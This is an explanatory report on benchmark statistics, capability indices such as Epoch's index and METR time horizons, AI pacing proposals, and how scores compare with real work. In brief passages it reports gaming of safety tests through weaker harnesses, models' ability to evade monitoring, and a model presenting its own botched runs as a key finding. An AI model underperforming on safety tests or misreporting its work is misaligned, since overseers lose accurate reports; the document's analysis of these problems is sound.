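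Readers often have only the total scores. For such cases, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On 500 items with scores near 80%, that standard error is 1.8 points, so a gap should exceed about 3.5 points before a reader treats it as probably more than chance.

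NIST fits a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In a test with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this gave more precise estimates than simple averages. But it depends on more assumptions, so it suits evaluators who have a statistician better than people reading a results table.

### The best of several settings

Reporting only the best score from several effort settings favours lucky runs, as does choosing among private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena. If six settings are equally good and each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be 3.8 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using the first runs only to choose a setting, then running that setting again and reporting only the new score. If the setting may have been chosen because it happened to suit the particular test items,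 the second run also needs different items.

Keeping the best of several outputs is different, because the user really gets a better one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three programs on one set of flights raised the typical score on another set by 0.0081. They first had to reject ten of the 312 runs for breaking the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

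The choice of prompt or judge model adds error that ordinary confidence intervals don't include. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that the problem grows with more data, because the interval shrinks while the error from the judge remains. On Chatbot Arena data, a procedure that accounted for these choices reduced the room for gaming the score by about 43%.

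### How many items it takes to detect 5 points

Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired test:

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{runs}}/K}{\delta^2}$$

The variances now refer to the difference between two models, and *δ* is the difference the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5-point difference between models that score near 50%, the answer depends on how similar the models are:

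| Runs per item for each model | Moderately similar models | Very similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 items | 780 items |
| 4 | 520 items | 310 items |
| 10 | 370 items | 220 items |
| Unlimited | 260 items | 160 items |

The middle column uses Miller's assumption that success rates are evenly spread, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference without run-to-run noise takes 969 items, but that figure is based on an item variance of 1/9. Under the stated assumptions the variance is 1/12, which gives 727 items. The right-hand column uses Wang's rule of thumb and treats a fifth of the variance as item noise, roughly the most Wang typically found on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

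With only 41 problems, Tier 4 is far too small on either assumption. Even unlimited runs could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 13 points between models that score near 50%.

Bjarnason and colleagues give much more encouraging figures for SWE-bench Verified. They put the number of runs needed for each model at nine to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. But they count only run-to-run noise, so a significant result would show that one model is better at the benchmark's 500 repairs, but not necessarily at repairing software in general.

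### What a score report should contain

Official guidance now asks for some of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026, and the news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. An interval alone is not enough for a reader to judge a difference between two models. A useful report would give:

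- the number of items, the number of runs per item and the number of correct answers
- a 95% interval, with the method and whether it covers the choice of items, run-to-run noise or both
- the number of groups of related items, and a clustered standard error if there are enough groups
- the difference between the models on the same items, with its own interval
- every setting the tester tried, and whether the published score comes from a new run
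- the smallest difference the test could reliably detect
- each model's result on every item.

Per-item results let readers make any paired comparison themselves. Owners of private benchmarks can publish these results without revealing the problems by numbering the items and listing which ones each model solved.

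## Combining benchmarks into one scale and using it for decisions

A benchmark separates models only while their scores stay well away from 0% and 100%. FrontierMath's Tier 4 did this for about a year, which is too short to show whether AI progress has sped up since 2022. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives two examples of differences between models that a single test misses. The first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though the second was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

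Researchers track AI progress over longer periods in two ways. Epoch AI puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale, while METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. AI companies are now discussing whether to slow development when measures like these reach agreed levels, so errors in them could have serious consequences.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that

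$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b* and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep because a small gain in ability lets a model solve most of them. A gain of half a unit raises a score from 50% to 62% if the slope is 1, and to 92% if it is 5. The same gain adds much less near the top of the scale. With a slope of 1, it raises a score of 98.0% only to 98.8%.

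Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Here is an invented case with three models:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark's difficulty is 0. Model A scored 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 0. Model B scored 88% on it, so its ability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. B scored only 12% on the new benchmark, and ln(0.12/0.88) is about −2, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B's ability, at 4. Model C scored 73% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. C is therefore 5 units more able than A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score 99% on the old benchmark and A would score 2% on the new one.

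The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If a formatting problem had cut B's score on the new benchmark from 12% to 7%, the estimate of C's ability would have risen from 5 to 5.6, even though C itself had not changed. Real data contain many such links, so a single bad score does less harm. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores.

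The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so both have to be chosen, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses more familiar reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). These two models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points.

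### What the long record shows

Ho and colleagues found that the best available models were improving by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that the yearly gain nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

However, their method falsely detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The later Epoch report is better evidence because it tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

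The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. The acceleration may therefore be weaker in other kinds of work.

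### Faults that carry over from the benchmarks

A combined index doesn't remove the faults of the tests behind it. In Digital Applied's listing, GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. If these were treated as one benchmark with a slope of 1 and there were no other data, the model would appear to have gained 1.6 units, more than the 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Index builders therefore have to enter the two versions as separate benchmarks.

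The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when every model scores close to zero, because such scores barely distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests.

The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each one counts. If Epoch split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even without new data. An index based on individual questions avoids this. Epoch built one for mathematics from FrontierMath, two older sets of problems and results from MathArena, and estimated a difficulty and a slope for every question. Most developers publish only total scores, so such an index isn't yet possible across all subjects.

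### Is one number enough?

Epoch's index puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 16 points above GPT-5. That gap is four-fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Based on these figures, a company that wants a model for programming would choose Fable 5.1, but it could not tell that from Astra's overall score.

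Fable 5.1's lead of 3 points is small. Ho and colleagues' 2025 measurements imply a pace of about 13 points a year, so if the software scores use the same scale, Fable 5.1 is less than three months ahead. The difference in price or harness could easily matter more.

Ho and colleagues tested the single-ability assumption by comparing each model's scores with their formula's predictions. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch had earlier found a second dimension in the same data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which it called "Claudiness".

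A single combined score is good enough for following progress over several years, when models improve at nearly everything. It's a poor way to choose between the current leading models, because their overall abilities are close and much of the difference between them comes from their specialities.

### METR's time horizon

An index score of 166 means little to anyone who doesn't know the other models on the scale. A time horizon is easier to picture because it is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

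*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times its testers took while checking the task.

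METR then runs the model six times on every task, checks for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

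The curve describes averages over many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used 228 tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5.3 hours. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days among models released since 2023. The tasks soon became too easy. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

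METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

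The two scales agree fairly well. Using METR's 2025 data, Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is limited convergent evidence, because both scales rely on many programming tests.

### What critics dispute, and how METR replies

Human time may be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of less than 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of an hour. That increase covers most of the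 2-to-30-minute range, so the trend in horizons probably exaggerates how much models improved between those releases.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks are tasks such as web searches, while its long ones require specialist knowledge of machine learning. If so, a rising time horizon reflects a mixture of knowledge, problem-solving and the ability to keep going. METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, which accepts much of this criticism. The mixture is not a problem for estimating how hard a software task AI can complete, but it matters for forecasts about other fields, where long tasks may require knowledge that developers have not trained models on.

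The human times are uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, which matter most now. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

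The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced some of its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledges that the new tasks slightly changed what it was measuring, but considers them better. The doubling time is still more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

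Other critics object to a success rate of 50%, since few employers would accept it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a very similar trend, but it says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Under the formula, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% and a *β* of 1 would have a 99% horizon of only 73 seconds, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

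Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a claim METR does not make. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times know no more about the project than a new employee would. Models did worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. It found similarly exponential growth, but the horizons themselves differed widely between fields.

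### Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models. They would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The main yardstick would be pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

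$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every such token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower values are better. Loss can be measured without mathematics problems or bug reports. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

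Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that developers need shared measures, because the world must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

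| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss on OpenAI's curve, though nearly three years separate them. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

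*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan to relying on loss. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Limiting only pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has found signs that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

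Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The measure of overall ability is an index rather than a single test such as Tier 4 or SWE-bench Pro. An index makes sense here because a limit has to be set above current models' scores, and Tier 4 has no room left above them.

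Anthropic made its index by copying Epoch AI's software and adding its own data. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks. A shared limit of 170, for example, would represent different levels of capability on the two scales.

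Developers would do most of the measuring themselves. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit its efforts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access its internal risk teams have.

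METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions. Capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could report the removal. Other people may therefore be unable to check a number that an outside evaluator has vouched for.

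### Objections to limits on scores

The strongest practical objection to a limit on overall ability is that existing models' scores change each time Epoch or Anthropic adds benchmarks and refits the formula. A model at 168 could exceed a limit of 170 after a refit, without any new training. To prevent this, companies would have to agree on a fixed set of benchmarks, which models would eventually saturate.

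Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that under a limit on models' loss or overall ability, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them on large models. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could catch up quickly, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime. This problem is somewhat worse under a limit on overall ability, because a limit on loss still lets companies use their improvements in reinforcement learning.

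Larsen and colleagues also give an extreme example of cheating on loss. A model that never produced the letter Z would assign some tokens zero probability, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective or a different way of dividing text into tokens was cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforces it, though Pachocki did not name anyone to do so. They think a delay is useful even if progress later speeds up.

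Comparing companies is difficult on either measure. Each developer calculates loss with its own software and text, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing all the models on the same text.

### Compute as an alternative

Governments can also set thresholds on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't measure an ability score until the model exists. Compute also doesn't depend on prompts, harnesses or answer keys.

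But the same amount of compute produces better models every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ two years earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

This is already a practical problem for a compute threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than that (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

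Another approach is to limit the total compute a company uses to make its models more capable, instead of the compute used for each model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for what counts towards the total. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects to avoid the limit. A limit on total compute slows experiments as well as large training runs, so it slows the discovery of better methods.

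Compute therefore works best as a first filter that shows which models need testing. If the tests are sound, ability scores are better for deciding what a model's developer must do.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks, and the incentives they create

Many developers' safety frameworks already tie decisions to capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. They then test for these capabilities and use the results when deciding whether to continue development or release a model. In one kind of test, novices carry out a simulated version of the dangerous steps with and without the model, and the evaluator compares their success rates.

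Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, notes that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same "if-then" commitment, because it requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold. The weakness is that such a commitment works only if tests accurately show when a model has reached that threshold.

Scores in mathematics and general programming seldom show directly that a model is dangerous. They are more useful as a warning that ability has jumped and that tests for specific dangers need repeating. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its version of the index this way, to track the pace of progress, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Programming is more closely connected to one risk, that AI will speed up AI research, and METR chose many of its tasks with that risk in mind.

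High scores help developers attract customers and investors, but safety thresholds give them a reason to score low. A company can do both without reporting a false number by using its best harness and a large token budget for the scores it announces at launch, then a plain harness and a small budget for the safety tests. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A model can also score low on safety tests because it refuses dangerous tasks.

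Judging every safety threshold by the highest score anyone has obtained, including any score the developer advertises, would remove much of the temptation. An outside evaluator could also run the safety tests with the settings from the launch announcement.

The rule must also account for uncertainty in the measurement. Suppose a framework required stricter security once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of its uncertainty interval was 66 hours. A rule based on the estimate would not have required stricter security, while a rule based on the upper end would have. Using the upper end is safer, and it gives developers a reason to pay for more and better tasks, since a more precise measurement is then the cheapest way to show that a model is below the threshold.

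## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

A higher benchmark score matters to an employer only if the model also does better work outside the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that most benchmarks set narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, while real jobs are messier and more open-ended. Epoch's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Some researchers have therefore given models whole assignments from employers and clients. Others have asked experienced programmers to judge AI-written code, or timed them as they worked with AI.

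### Tasks from Epoch's own staff

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the best combined benchmark score did not guarantee acceptable work.

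*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test from October with slightly older models. Epoch AI chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then graded the work against a rubric of requirements it would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to AI.

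Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but drew a chart too crowded to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

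A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the task. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time will complete the task only about 1% of the time, while a model that meets each one 95% of the time will complete it about 60% of the time. Rubric scores can therefore rise steadily for a long time with little practical benefit before further gains make a large difference.

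Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense in a test of AI's current limits, but the average score then leaves out some of the work that AI can do.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are weak evidence about other employers. Epoch wrote the tasks, set the standard and judged the results, and some of its requirements reflect its own style. Another employer might have accepted the crowded chart or cared much more about speed and cost.

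### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including software, architecture and video animation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and that evaluators at CAIS compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

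In October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. The harness was also stronger than in earlier tests, so the rise was not due to the model alone. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

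These results fit the models' order on Epoch's index. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 169 in October, and their automation rates are about the same. Fable 5.2, which ranks above them, completes about twice as many projects. Benchmark scores are a much less reliable guide to the share of projects a model can complete. At the end of 2025, leading models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified but completed almost none of these projects.

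Fable 5.2 can match a professional on 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and still fail Epoch's test. The index counts individual successes, while Epoch's test measures whether Epoch could rely on a model for a type of work. An employer would still have to check all the work of a model that succeeds 41% of the time.

Scores also depend heavily on which professional work is tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety software lowered both scores by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The legal and financial tasks are also very hard and are graded without partial credit by default.

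### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers reject

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because people can review the same code that the tests graded. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

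METR (2026) later ran a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The tasks were much smaller than those in the 2025 study, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

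Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, and the unadjusted rates averaged 35 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% figure is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins do not include this uncertainty. But even the lower end would raise the adjusted merge rate only to about 42%, so noise in the reviews does not explain the whole gap.

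METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 18%, but METR's results changed little when it corrected for the rate it found.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The reasons for rejection also show that the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so test scores can miss progress. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores over the whole period, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had led the field when they came out, so there is little evidence that the gap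 was growing.

METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But it gave each model only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. FrontierCode, which includes maintainers' criteria in its grading, is a better guide to them.

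### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR has also measured whether AI saves programmers time. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract that describes the trial.

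Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both they and outside experts had expected AI to save time. The result is more surprising because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

A benchmark doesn't count the time people spend instructing a model and checking its work. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, the instructions and checking take *c* minutes, and the model's work is usable with probability *p*. If the programmer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the average time with AI is

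$$T = c + (1-p)h$$

AI saves time on average only if *c*, the time spent instructing the model and checking its work, is less than *ph*, where *p* is the probability that the work is good enough to keep and *h* is the time the task takes by hand. Take a hypothetical one-hour task that needs 25 minutes of instructing and checking. If the model succeeds half the time and failures are redone by hand, the average time is 55 minutes. But if half of those successes pass the tests without being good enough to keep, *p* falls to 25% and the average rises to 70 minutes, 17% longer than working by hand. A model with a respectable score can therefore slow down someone who already knows the code well.

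In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will find no saving.

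METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

### Where the gains carried over

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

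Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, with an automation rate of 15.8% compared with 4.2%. The gain in scores therefore coincided with a gain in people's work, though the two figures measure different things. METR used only one task, which resembles a benchmark item because a computer can measure how fast a program runs.

Engineers also used agents for very large code rewrites in 2026. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the rewrite would once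 have taken a whole team a year or two.

These rewrites are similar to MirrorCode's tasks, because the old program shows in detail what the new one should do. They are good evidence that models can do such work on a commercial scale, but weaker evidence of how much time AI saves. Nobody did the same rewrite without AI, and the 2025 trial showed that programmers can misjudge the time saved. People are also less likely to write about rewrites that failed.

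In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at other firms over the same period. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A benchmark that measures only how well a model writes code would miss this bottleneck in review.

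### Competing explanations of the gap

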